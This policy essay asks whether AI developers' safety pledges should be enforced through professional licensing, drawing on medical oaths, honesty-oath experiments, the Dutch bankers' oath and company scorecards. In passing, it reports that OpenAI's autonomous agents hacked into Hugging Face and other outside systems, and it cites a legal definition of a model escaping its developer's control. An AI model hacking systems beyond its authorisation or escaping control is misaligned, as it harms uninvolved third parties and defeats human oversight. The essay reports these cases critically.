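# Should AI developers' safety pledges be backed by professional licensing, as medicine's codes of ethics are?

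## Oaths, codes and licences, and the question for AI developers

Under medical licensing, a government decides who may practise medicine and withdraws that permission from doctors who abuse it. Doctors also swear oaths, and their associations publish codes of ethics, but only the licence gives a public body the power to end a career. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) also make safety promises, but they usually face few consequences for breaking them. Six technology companies signed the Joint Commitment, a voluntary accord on AI safety, at the White House on 29 September 2026. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Some scholars want to enforce AI safety more strongly by requiring engineers to hold a licence that they could lose.

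A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, puts the cost at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. These developers' safety promises matter to outsiders because a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, or that breaks into other people's computers, harms people who never agreed to the risk and cannot check the model themselves.

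California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Outsiders have already suffered lesser harm, as when autonomous agents from OpenAI hacked into the technology company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 (Gosier, *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers*,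 2026).

### Four ways to bind a doctor

An oath is a solemn personal promise about how one will act in a role. The classical Hippocratic Oath leaves punishment to fate rather than to any official. Doctors who swear it hope to prosper if they keep it and to suffer the reverse if they break it. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in Britain, told Green (2024), for *Public perceptions of the Hippocratic Oath in the U.K. 2023*, that it takes no position on whether doctors swear the oath, does not require it for a licence and keeps no record of who has sworn it. About 70% of UK medical schools use an oath. Patients tend to assume that every doctor takes it, and 88% of the 106 adults in Green's survey believed that their regular doctor had done so.

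A code of ethics is the written rules of conduct that a profession's association adopts. The best-known American code is that of the American Medical Association (AMA), a membership body for doctors. It is far more detailed than any oath, and its verbs indicate how binding its guidance is: "must" leaves the doctor no discretion, "should" applies in most cases, and "may" marks what is permissible under stated conditions. The AMA's *Preface & Preamble* to the code describes its opening principles as "not laws, but standards of conduct". A doctor who breaches the code can lose membership of a medical society, but doctors can practise without belonging to one.

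Computing's two big professional associations, the ACM and the IEEE, already publish codes of ethics, but the harshest penalty either can impose on a member is expulsion. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, points out that expulsion does not affect anyone's ability to work, because software engineers in most countries need no licence.

A practice licence is legal permission for a named person to do work that the law forbids to everyone else. Each US state has a statute, usually called a Medical Practice Act, that sets the requirements and creates a licensing board to apply them. The *Guide to Medical Regulation in the United States*, published by the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents these boards, describes medical practice as a privilege granted by the people of a state, not an inherent right. A board typically consists of volunteer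 doctors and members of the public, usually appointed by the governor, and doctors' fees fund its work. Doctors therefore largely judge other doctors, but with the state's power. Licensing keeps unqualified people out, but it matters for keeping promises because the board can take a licence away.

Taking away a doctor's licence requires a disciplinary proceeding, which runs from a complaint through an investigation and a hearing to a sanction. The usual ground is unprofessional conduct, which each state defines in its own law. Examples in the FSMB's *About Physician Discipline* include fraud, neglect of a patient, and failure to meet the standard of care, meaning the level of skill and caution against which a board or court judges a professional's decision. Sanctions range from a reprimand through fines, compulsory training, probation, restrictions and suspension to revocation, which bars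 the doctor from practising in that state.

A malpractice suit is a separate matter, in which a patient sues for harm caused by substandard work and the usual remedy is money. Insurers sometimes settle these claims without consulting the doctor or establishing fault, which is one reason the FSMB considers malpractice claims an unreliable measure of competence. Boards still use the claims as leads, and some automatically open an investigation once a doctor has a certain number of settlements.

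| | Who makes the rule | Who can punish a breach | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oath | Tradition or the medical school supplies the words; the doctor adopts them | Nobody with legal power | Bad conscience, loss of reputation |
| Code of ethics | The profession's association | The association, against its own members | Censure or expulsion from the association |
| Practice licence | The legislature | Prosecutors and courts, against people who practise without one | Criminal penalties |
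| Disciplinary proceeding | The legislature defines unprofessional conduct; the board applies the definition | The licensing board | Anything from a reprimand to revocation |
| AI company's safety pledge | The company, sometimes together with a government | Usually nobody; California, in some cases | Loss of reputation; civil penalties in California |

The last row needs a qualification, because California law already backs part of what companies promise. SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and sets civil penalties for violations. The duty to comply falls on the company, though, and no engineer or executive can lose the right to work under the law.

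### What "licensing AI" can mean

People who argue about licensing AI are often arguing about different things. The licence could belong to a person, a company or a model.

Sharma (2025), a law professor, wants individual engineers to need a licence to build commercial AI products. Mittelstadt had earlier suggested starting with developers of systems that carry elevated risk or serve the public sector, such as facial recognition for the police.

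A company licence is legal permission for a firm to develop AI. The essay *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* argues against a version in which only certain licensed organisations could build state-of-the-art models. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes one scheme in which a firm gets a single licence before development begins and must keep meeting conditions through training and release. In another, each stage has its own licence, and the owners of the hardware might need a different one from the developers.

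A model licence is permission to train or release one AI system. The usual precedent is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which uses trials to decide whether a company may sell a drug. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation: the government requires a minimum of experiments and bases its licensing decision at least partly on them. They warn that a simple copy of this approach would suit frontier AI badly. A draft US Senate bill would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The power to block is close to a model licence, but developers could go ahead until an official stopped them, rather than having to wait for approval.

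Some proposals fall between these types. The campaign group ControlAI wants to require a training licence for any developer that plans to train a model using more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer would hold the licence, but whether it needed one would depend on how much computation it planned to use for a particular model.

Suppose a company has promised to test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, but releases one untested because it is short of time. If engineers needed practice licences, a board would try to find out which engineer approved the release. That engineer could lose the right to do such work, while the company carried on with somebody else. If the company needed a licence, a regulator could halt all its development. If each model needed a licence, the release would have been unlawful, because the company would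 not have had the test results required to get one.

An argument against one kind of licence may therefore not apply to another. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for an AI licensing agency, *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), a commentary from the US think tank Brookings, objected that licensing would be impractical and anti-competitive. It still supported binding standards and a dedicated regulator. The worry about competition is strongest where the licence decides which firms may enter the market. Licensing engineers could raise similar problems by limiting how many people can do the work, but that is a separate objection and needs different evidence.

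Medicine uses all three kinds of control. Doctors need licences, hospitals need permission to operate, and drugs need approval. But its oaths, codes and disciplinary proceedings apply to individuals, and the proposal to treat AI engineers like doctors depends on that part of the system. The discussion here therefore starts with licences for individuals, then turns to company and model licences as alternatives.

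### A question that evidence could answer

Would the threat of losing a licence make AI developers keep safety promises they would otherwise break?

To back safety pledges as medical licensing backs medicine's codes of ethics, a licence would have to change decisions before a disaster rather than only punish people afterwards, and it would have to influence developers who are not already careful. Direct evidence is scarce. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found no general licensing standard for software work, and several countries did not recognise it as a regulated profession. The remaining evidence is indirect and concerns how doctors behave under the threat of losing their licence, how AI companies behave without that threat, and how similar the two situations are.

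AI developers' safety pledges should be backed by professional licensing only if five conditions hold: the rule is clear enough that a breach can be identified, someone notices the breach, a body has the power to act on it, the sanction is severe, and the offender cannot easily avoid it by moving to another jurisdiction.

These conditions multiply. If someone notices half of all breaches, a board punishes half of those, and half of the people it punishes find the same work abroad, the expected penalty is ½ × ½ × ½, or an eighth, of the penalty on paper. A developer who weighed only the gain against the expected penalty would break any promise whose breach was worth more than that. If any factor is zero, so is the expected penalty, however harsh the statute. This calculation leaves out people who keep promises for other reasons, and Sharma expects a profession to work partly by building a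 culture of social responsibility.

Some of medicine's rules are clearer than others. An investigator can check whether record keeping was inadequate, but "the accepted standard of care" presupposes that practitioners agree on what good work is. AI principles are often vaguer than either. Mittelstadt observes that words such as "fairness" and "dignity" have several reasonable meanings that lead to different practical requirements, so two developers could do opposite things and both claim to have complied. A pledge to run a named test before release is clearer, because anyone with access to the records can see whether the company ran it.

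Misconduct in AI development is hard to notice because few people outside the company can see the work. Patients, colleagues, hospitals and government agencies can all report a doctor, and even so the FSMB found under-reporting serious enough to adopt a policy against it in 2016. No one in a patient's position watches an AI model being built. Mittelstadt writes that developers may never see the effects of their design choices, and that a problem can rarely be traced to one member of a team. SB 53 helps a little by requiring frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can file reports too, but most of what there is to report happens inside the company.

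A medical board can investigate a doctor, hold hearings and, if the doctor poses an immediate danger to patients, suspend the licence before the investigation ends. The Joint Commitment did not come with a body that had these powers.

How much a sanction hurts depends on the licence's scope of practice, meaning the acts that legally require the licence. A doctor who loses the licence can do almost none of the work they trained for. If an AI licence covered only the training of frontier models, an engineer who lost it could still write other software, perhaps for the same employer. A wider scope would make the loss more painful, but it would also require licences for many programmers whose work endangers nobody.

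The revocation of an American medical licence takes effect in only one state, so medical boards have had to build a system to stop doctors from moving quietly to another. The Federation of State Medical Boards keeps more than two million physician records and alerts a board within 24 hours when another state disciplines one of its licence holders. Boards typically receive thousands of these alerts a year, and each board decides for itself what to do. No comparable network exists for AI engineers, inside the United States or between countries. An engineer who moves abroad can also still help to build a model that people at home use as soon as it is released, whereas a doctor who moves abroad stops treating patients at home.

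## What swearing an oath changes

An oath with no legal penalty behind it can affect conduct only if the person who swore it cares about the promise. Researchers have tested how much such oaths affect conduct.

### What doctors swear

The classical Hippocratic Oath is a Greek text, probably from the fifth or fourth century BC, and historians doubt that Hippocrates wrote it. The doctor swears by Apollo and other gods of healing to treat his teacher as a parent and to teach the teacher's sons without a fee. He promises to use treatment to help the sick, according to his ability and judgement, and to keep them from harm and injustice. He will not give anyone a deadly drug, even if asked, or give a woman a pessary to cause an abortion. He will not use the knife, even on people with bladder stones, but will leave that work to specialists. He will not have sex with anyone in a patient's household,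 and he will keep quiet about what he sees and hears there.

Few doctors now swear those exact words. Medieval Christian versions dropped the pagan gods. In 1948 the World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, adopted a pledge called the Declaration of Geneva in response to the crimes of Nazi doctors. A 2017 revision added respect for the patient's autonomy. In 1964 the American doctor Louis Lasagna wrote another popular version, which leaves out the bans on abortion and surgery. Nearly every American medical school has its students take some oath, but the wording differs by school, and some classes write their own.

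The classical Hippocratic oath promises to keep patients from harm, but it does not contain the phrase "First, do no harm". Nor does it put that promise first, and a doctor who did so literally could hardly operate or give chemotherapy. The closest Hippocratic line is in the *Epidemics*, which advises doctors to help, or at least not to harm. The misquotation has reached the debate about AI. In a TIME article, *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say*, Suskind (2025), a surgeon at the University of Chicago, recalls watching a son recite the phrase at a medical school ceremony and complains that AI engineers never pledge it. Suskind then attributes four vows to the Hippocratic Oath. One resembles the classical promise to help the sick and not to wrong them. The vow to respect patients' autonomy matches the Declaration of Geneva, and the vows to admit ignorance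 and to prefer prevention to cure come from Lasagna's oath.

A doctor who breaks the oath faces no legal consequence for that alone. The classical oath, the AMA's first code of 1847 and modern law all require confidentiality, but a medical board that disciplines a doctor for gossiping about a patient does so under the law. The classical oath also forbids removing bladder stones, but the law allows it, and boards do not discipline surgeons for doing it.

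### Which promises make people more honest

Nearly all American doctors have sworn an oath, and the few who have not may differ in other ways, so comparing the two groups would reveal little about the oath's effect. Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random who swears. *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the largest, which compared 21 honesty oaths with no oath among 21,506 people in Britain and the United States.

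Participants sorted odd and even numbers against the clock and earned a penny for every second they had left. They then reported their earnings and paid 35% of the reported amount as a tax, which went to the Red Cross. Someone who earned £1 would keep 65p if they reported all of it and the whole pound if they reported nothing. The researchers knew each person's true earnings, so they could see exactly how much each person hid.

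People who took no oath reported 82.3% of their income on average, compared with 86.2% across all the oaths. Ten of the 21 wordings made a statistically reliable difference, of 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The table gives the results for some of them. Each of the longer oaths, except the one that names the task, adds to the plain declaration or changes its verb.

| What participants promised or affirmed | Average share of income reported | Participants who under-reported |
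|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no oath) | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| To provide honest information in the study (the plain declaration) | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| To provide honest information when reporting their final income from the sorting task | 89.7% | 18.5% |
| That they understood misreporting was forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| That dishonest reporting was a fraudulent way to get undeserved money | 88.2% | 22.2% |
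| That they were an honest person | 84.7% | 27.8% |
| To be honest, swearing "upon my honor" | 84.5% | 28.1% |
| To be honest in order to earn fellow citizens' trust | 82.7% | 28.8% |

The most effective oath named the exact act in which people would be tempted to lie. It also seems to have affected the worst offenders, since the share of people who reported no income fell from 9.4% without an oath to 4.8% with this one. Any measure meant to influence AI developers who are not already careful would need a similar effect.

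Appeals to honour, character, empathy and trust achieved little or nothing. A specific promise might do better because, according to a common theory of dishonesty, people cheat as far as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. It is harder to find an excuse for cheating after promising to report a particular number correctly than after making a vague promise. Zickfeld and colleagues suggest that appeals to reputation failed partly because the game was anonymous, so nobody had a chance to impress others. Such appeals might do better at a public ceremony, where medical students usually swear their oath.

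How and when people swore made some difference. Retyping the best oath raised reported income by 12.6 points over no oath, compared with 5.0 points for ticking a box, though for most wordings the method made little difference. People who swore immediately before reporting their income declared 87.4% of it, against 85.0% for those who swore before the sorting task, a gap the researchers considered too small to be important. But the sorting task lasted two minutes at most, so this result may not hold for a doctor who faces temptation thirty years after swearing an oath at medical school.

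The ranking is tentative, because no wording was reliably better than the plain declaration once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. They also estimated that chance had inflated the top-ranked oath's result, and that its true advantage over no oath was closer to 7.4 points than 8.5. They never compared an oath with the same words shown as a reminder, so some of the effect may have come from reading about honesty rather than from promising to be honest.

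The stakes were also tiny. The average participant earned 49p and could gain only about 17p by lying. An AI company that skips a safety test to release a model before its rivals might gain many millions of dollars, and the experiment did not test how well an oath would hold up against an incentive that large.

The team had hoped to learn more about outside pressures, and some members proposed adding features such as punishment to an oath. Two proposals that went beyond wording made the shortlist, but the group voted to drop them because the design had no condition that included the added feature without an oath. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether an oath has more effect when backed by a penalty.

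Loyalty to other people can cancel an oath's effect. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2023) describes seven experiments in which 7,566 people in Britain, the United States and Mexico could earn money by lying about a private die roll or guess. An honesty oath on its own cut the odds of a dishonest report by about a fifth. But participants who swore the oath and were also committed to a partner, for example because the two split their winnings, cheated about as much as people who had neither an oath nor a partner.

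*Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* provides similar evidence from an experiment in which future managers could take a truth-telling oath before sending messages to another player. The share of dishonest messages fell from 56% to 41%, a drop that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The oath more than halved lies that benefited the sender at the receiver's expense, but had much less effect on lies that benefited both.

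The oaths had the least effect under conditions like those in which AI developers work. Developers resemble the people with partners more than the people alone at a screen. They work in teams, and many own shares that gain value when the company does well. An engineer who conceals a bad test result may be protecting colleagues' work and savings, and may believe that an early release will benefit the public too.

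### Reading a code of ethics

People can read a code of ethics without promising anything, so it commits them to less than an oath does. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the ACM, one of the two big computing associations. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States and asked each to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then chose what to do in 11 dilemmas, most based on questions programmers had posted online.

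The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 dilemmas, for students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only when it detected an official test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code said they would build the test-evading software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

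The study was small enough to miss a modest effect, and it measured what people said they would do. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment tested what the code adds to such a general statement. In other fields, several earlier studies found that people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, while others found no effect.

When asked about news stories, 19 of the students brought up the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them would have built the software. McNamara and colleagues suggest that stories of real consequences might influence developers more than principles do. That fits the finding that specific oaths did best, although students who follow the news may already have been more careful.

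Volkswagen's engineers knew without a code of ethics that something was wrong. They objected to their managers about the software but did not go to the authorities.

### The Dutch bankers' oath

The Netherlands has tried something close to an enforced oath for AI developers, but for bankers. After the financial crisis, the share of Dutch people who trusted banks fell from 53% in 2009 to 26% in 2014, according to a survey cited in *Evaluatie tuchtrecht bankmedewerkers* (Herregodts, Winter and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation of the disciplinary system for bank staff. The banks' trade association introduced an oath for directors in 2010. Parliament later wrote it into law and extended it to ordinary employees from 2015.

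The oath covers nearly everyone in a Dutch bank, both employees and outside workers who carry out banking business or its essential support processes. They swear or solemnly promise to work ethically and with care, to balance the interests of customers, shareholders, employees and society while putting the customer's at the centre, to obey the law and to keep secrets. Most of these promises are broad, more like "I am an honest person" than a promise to report one figure correctly.

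Since April 2015 Dutch law has also required banks to put these employees under a disciplinary scheme run by an independent outside body. Other financial firms must administer the oath, but the law requires a disciplinary scheme only for banks. The trade association chose a foundation, the Stichting Tuchtrecht Banken, to run it. The foundation's general director receives reports of misconduct, can start an investigation without a report, and decides whether to drop a case, offer a settlement or bring a complaint before a disciplinary committee. The employee can appeal to a second committee. The foundation also keeps a disciplinary register that certain organisations can consult.

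The Dutch system disciplines bank staff without requiring them to hold a state licence. The law instead requires banks to make their staff swear the oath and submit to discipline. An AI law could similarly require each frontier developer to put its staff under an outside disciplinary body. Lawmakers would then not have to define which engineers need a licence. The system would also cover managers and support staff, who can pressure an engineer or withhold information without writing any code.

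The foundation handles few cases. Herregodts and colleagues surveyed every bank employee whose case had involved the foundation in 2022 or 2023 and was complete. There were 71 of them, in an industry that employs tens of thousands. The low number could mean that bankers behave well or that nobody reports them. We cannot tell which from the count alone, and customers are poorly placed to help because they often cannot tell good financial advice from bad, even afterwards.

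Weitzel and Kirchler (2022), in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, avoided that problem by sending trained auditors, posing as customers, to 201 branches of two large Dutch banks between August 2019 and March 2020. Each auditor played a customer with €12,000 in savings who wanted to buy a car for €8,000 and asked about a loan. A widely used Dutch calculator put the sensible emergency reserve at €3,800, so the customer could afford the car from savings and would lose money by borrowing. The bank, however, would earn more from a loan.

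In a third of the visits, the auditor only presented the problem, and 46.3% of advisers recommended the loan more strongly than the savings. In another third, the auditor first said they had heard about the bankers' oath and asked what it was for, and 29.9% of advisers favored the loan. In the remaining visits, the auditor asked, without mentioning the oath, how the bank protected its customers' interests. In those visits 35.8% favored the loan, which was not reliably different from the 46.3% without any reminder.

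This is unusually good evidence about professional conduct, because the advisers were doing their real jobs and did not know anyone was studying them. But it measures the effect of a reminder, not of the oath, because all the advisers worked under the same law and there was no comparison group of bankers who had never sworn. If anything, the first figure is discouraging. More than four years after the oath and the disciplinary system took effect, nearly half of advisers still favoured the bank's product over the customer's interest when nobody raised the subject. They did so even though Dutch law had banned commissions on such sales since 2013, leaving only weaker incentives such as performance targets.

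It is also unclear why the reminder worked. Weitzel and Kirchler think that mentioning the oath may bring to mind a set of norms broader than concern for the customer. But an adviser might also become more careful because a customer who asks about the oath may know how to report someone for breaking it. The results for the two kinds of reminder were also close, at 20 advisers against 24 in groups of 67. The trial cannot show how much of the effect came from conscience and how much from fear of a complaint. For AI developers, that difference determines whether an oath would be enough or would need a disciplinary body to enforce it.

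People who design such rules seem prone to overestimate their effects. Before the results were known, Weitzel and Kirchler asked 122 Dutch experts in financial policy and regulation to predict what the auditors would find. The experts overestimated the effect of the reminder about the oath and wrongly expected the question about customers' interests to work just as well. Weitzel and Kirchler also cite an earlier trial with a similar method, in which an ethics training programme at a Dutch bank had no detectable effect on advice.

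The oath was supposed to restore trust, but there is reason to doubt that it could do so alone. Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval (2023) ran a laboratory game between advisers and investors and linked the results to a survey in the Netherlands. They found that oaths were neither necessary nor sufficient for investors to trust an adviser, because investors ultimately relied on their own experience. Bank customers gain this experience over the years, but outsiders have little experience with an AI company's safety testing.

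### Oaths for AI developers

Programmers had a choice of pledges long before the current AI boom. *Developer Ethics*, from the programming education site freeCodeCamp, lists several, including the Pledge of the Computing Professional, the Programmer's Oath and the Trustworthy Coder's Pledge. Honesty, integrity and fairness are recurring themes. Programmers decide for themselves whether to take one of these pledges.

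Suskind calls the proposed text for AI engineers the "Hinton Oath", after Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who has warned that AI could escape human control. Suskind offers its nine promises as a starting point for people who know the field better. Some are as broad as anything in the Hippocratic tradition, such as the promise to use one's skills to improve human life. Two could support a complaint. In one, the engineer promises to attribute the sources of training data, which an investigator could check. In the other, the engineer promises, "I will not create tools that cannot be overseen, controlled, or reversed", which addresses a central safety worry. That would be a demanding promise for anyone working on a model whose weights the company publishes, because the company cannot recall downloaded copies.

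The Oxford Oath comes from OCTAI, a University of Oxford project on theology and AI. OCTAI planned to write the first version at a two-day, invitation-only workshop, starting from a draft and a paper on lessons from the medical profession. It wanted a theologically informed commitment that secular scientists, engineers and other industry staff could also accept, and a document explaining the religious and ethical reasoning behind it. The 22 listed participants were mostly theologians and philosophers, with a few engineers, lawyers and technology entrepreneurs, and none worked for a frontier AI developer.

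OCTAI intended to take the finished oath to industry leaders, publish it in an academic journal and ask practitioners how well it worked. Its plans do not name any company or professional body that had agreed to adopt the oath, or include a procedure for dealing with someone who breaks it. Feedback from people who volunteer to take the oath would also be weak evidence of how it would affect the developers who most need restraining.

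Both projects follow medicine in having people affirm a general statement of values once, perhaps at graduation. The experiments support narrower oaths. Sebastian Hafenbrädl, who worked on the study of 21 oaths, recommends that employers avoid general pledges and spell out the behaviour they want in the task at hand, according to IESE Insight's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior*. He thinks oaths may be especially useful where employees report information that is hard to verify.

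Safety testing at an AI company is a good example of such work. Before each release, the engineer in charge could sign a statement that the team ran every test the company had promised and that the attached results are complete. The engineer would make this promise just before the decision it concerns, and could hardly break it without knowingly lying. The wording should still be based on trials with working developers. When Zickfeld and colleagues asked their own team of experts to predict which of the 21 oaths would do best, the predictions were almost unrelated to the results.

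## What AI companies have pledged and how far they kept to it

Most AI safety promises come from companies, not individual engineers. Few are as specific as a signed statement that a team ran a named set of tests.

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities with outsiders' help (red-teaming) and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to guard the weights of unreleased models, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy, and to reward outsiders who reported vulnerabilities. The other four commitments concerned labelling AI-generated content, reporting publicly on what models can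 and cannot do, researching risks to society, and applying AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe how the scope of these promises changed within two months. The July version covered only models more powerful than the best then available, such as GPT-4, so a company could release a weaker model without testing it and still keep its word. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. The signatories intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

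Companies made a further set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. The central promise concerns the safety framework, a document in which a company explains which dangers it will test for and what it will do if a model proves dangerous. Each company writes its own framework and can change it.

### Grading the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues graded all 16 signatories of the White House commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations, and looked for the answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

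The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came top with 25 points out of 30, or 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, the last to sign, came bottom with 13%. Scores also varied widely between promises. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them.

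A score of zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, since only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights, and some signatories hardly develop models at all, so they had few weights to protect.

Other choices raised the scores. Wang and colleagues gave a company credit for a constructive step even when its other conduct conflicted with it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many because they made no models that produce either.

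The two scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of their judgements, which Wang and colleagues call substantial agreement. When about half of all answers are "yes", two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so the scorers' result was only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Ambiguous wording was one of the main causes of disagreement. A tribunal would face the same difficulty, with a company's lawyers arguing for the most generous reading.

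The scores also don't measure whether the commitments changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies, but they may already have been doing more safety work. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories report what they did to meet each commitment, partly so that outsiders can tell which actions resulted from the commitments.

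Public documents can also leave out what happens inside a company. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on 29 September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The newspaper had seen company emails in which executives called for faster testing. OpenAI had the highest score in the study of the 2023 commitments, but a search of its published documents would not have found those emails.

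NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before. In a television interview on the day of the report, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said the company was increasingly focused on safety and was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". The halt is evidence that a company will sometimes stop without a legal order. But OpenAI made that decision itself, and outsiders cannot count on it to do the same next time.

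### Promises to pause

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each promised to pause on their own if their models approached specified levels of danger. By June 2026 all four had weakened or dropped that promise, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Sabina Nong, who led the index's evidence gathering, explained the changes in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026). She said Anthropic had promised in an earlier version of its framework to pause once it crossed certain thresholds, whatever its rivals did. Under the newest version, it will only consider pausing if its competitors do the same. OpenAI added similar conditions, while Google DeepMind and Meta removed the promise altogether.

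Some of the companies justify the change by pointing to their competitors. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, accuses them all of breaking promises but accepts that people inside the companies feel trapped, because a company that stopped alone would lose out to its rivals. If that is right, companies are least likely to keep a promise to pause when a new model is powerful enough to make a pause most necessary, because competitors are racing to match that model.

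It is debatable whether these companies broke a promise or only replaced it. A company that rewrites its framework before a model reaches the danger level never has to choose between pausing and breaking its word. Doctors, by contrast, cannot change the legal definition of unprofessional conduct before a hearing. If the threshold were measurable, a tribunal could enforce the old promise to stop by checking whether the company had stopped. A promise to consider stopping would be much harder to enforce, because a company could keep it by discussing the matter at one meeting.

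Between 2024 and 2026 the same four companies also dropped their earlier bans on military uses and sought defence partnerships. Anthropic kept two narrower limits, against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. No law enforced these limits, but in February 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models and lost the contract.

The Washington Post then reported a link between Anthropic's technology and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed about 120 girls. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that he did not know how the military had used the system, but that using it in such a strike would not violate the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision. Nong objects that these red lines restrict types of use, not outcomes, so a mistake by the model could contribute to many deaths without breaching them.

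### The 2026 scorecards

For the Future of Life Institute's index, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies from the United States, China and Europe on 37 indicators in six areas. They used evidence available by 3 June 2026, including survey answers. Anthropic came top with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. The three that failed were xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Grades for the safety frameworks alone ranged from B- for Anthropic to F, according to the institute's summary. The lowest marks were for plans to keep control of increasingly capable AI, where the highest grade was a D+, given to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*.

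The reviewers of the companies' safety frameworks objected that OpenAI's leaders can override the group that advises them on safety, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' consent. They also criticized xAI for having no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions, so the company could release a model that exceeds its danger threshold without breaking any rule it had set itself.

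The reviewers based these grades on their own standards of good practice rather than on the companies' pledges, so a company that had promised nothing could still fail. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks and that several reviewers share its concerns. Four of the nine companies did not answer the survey. One of them, the French company Mistral, told Axios that the method penalises developers who publish their models' weights and leave customers to add the safety controls they need.

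A newer scorecard, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026), does not rely on what companies disclose. It tests how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including when a user tries to trick them. It does not grade pledges, but if a company promised a particular refusal rate, outsiders could use a test of this kind to check it.

### The Joint Commitment and its deadlines

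Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Nvidia made the Joint Commitment. President Trump signed it with five of their chief executives and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Amazon and Microsoft, which made the 2023 commitments, did not sign it.

The accord fits on one page and contains four steps, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in detail. Each company will:

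- run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, covering areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking into other systems;
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the teams' and auditors' reports and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

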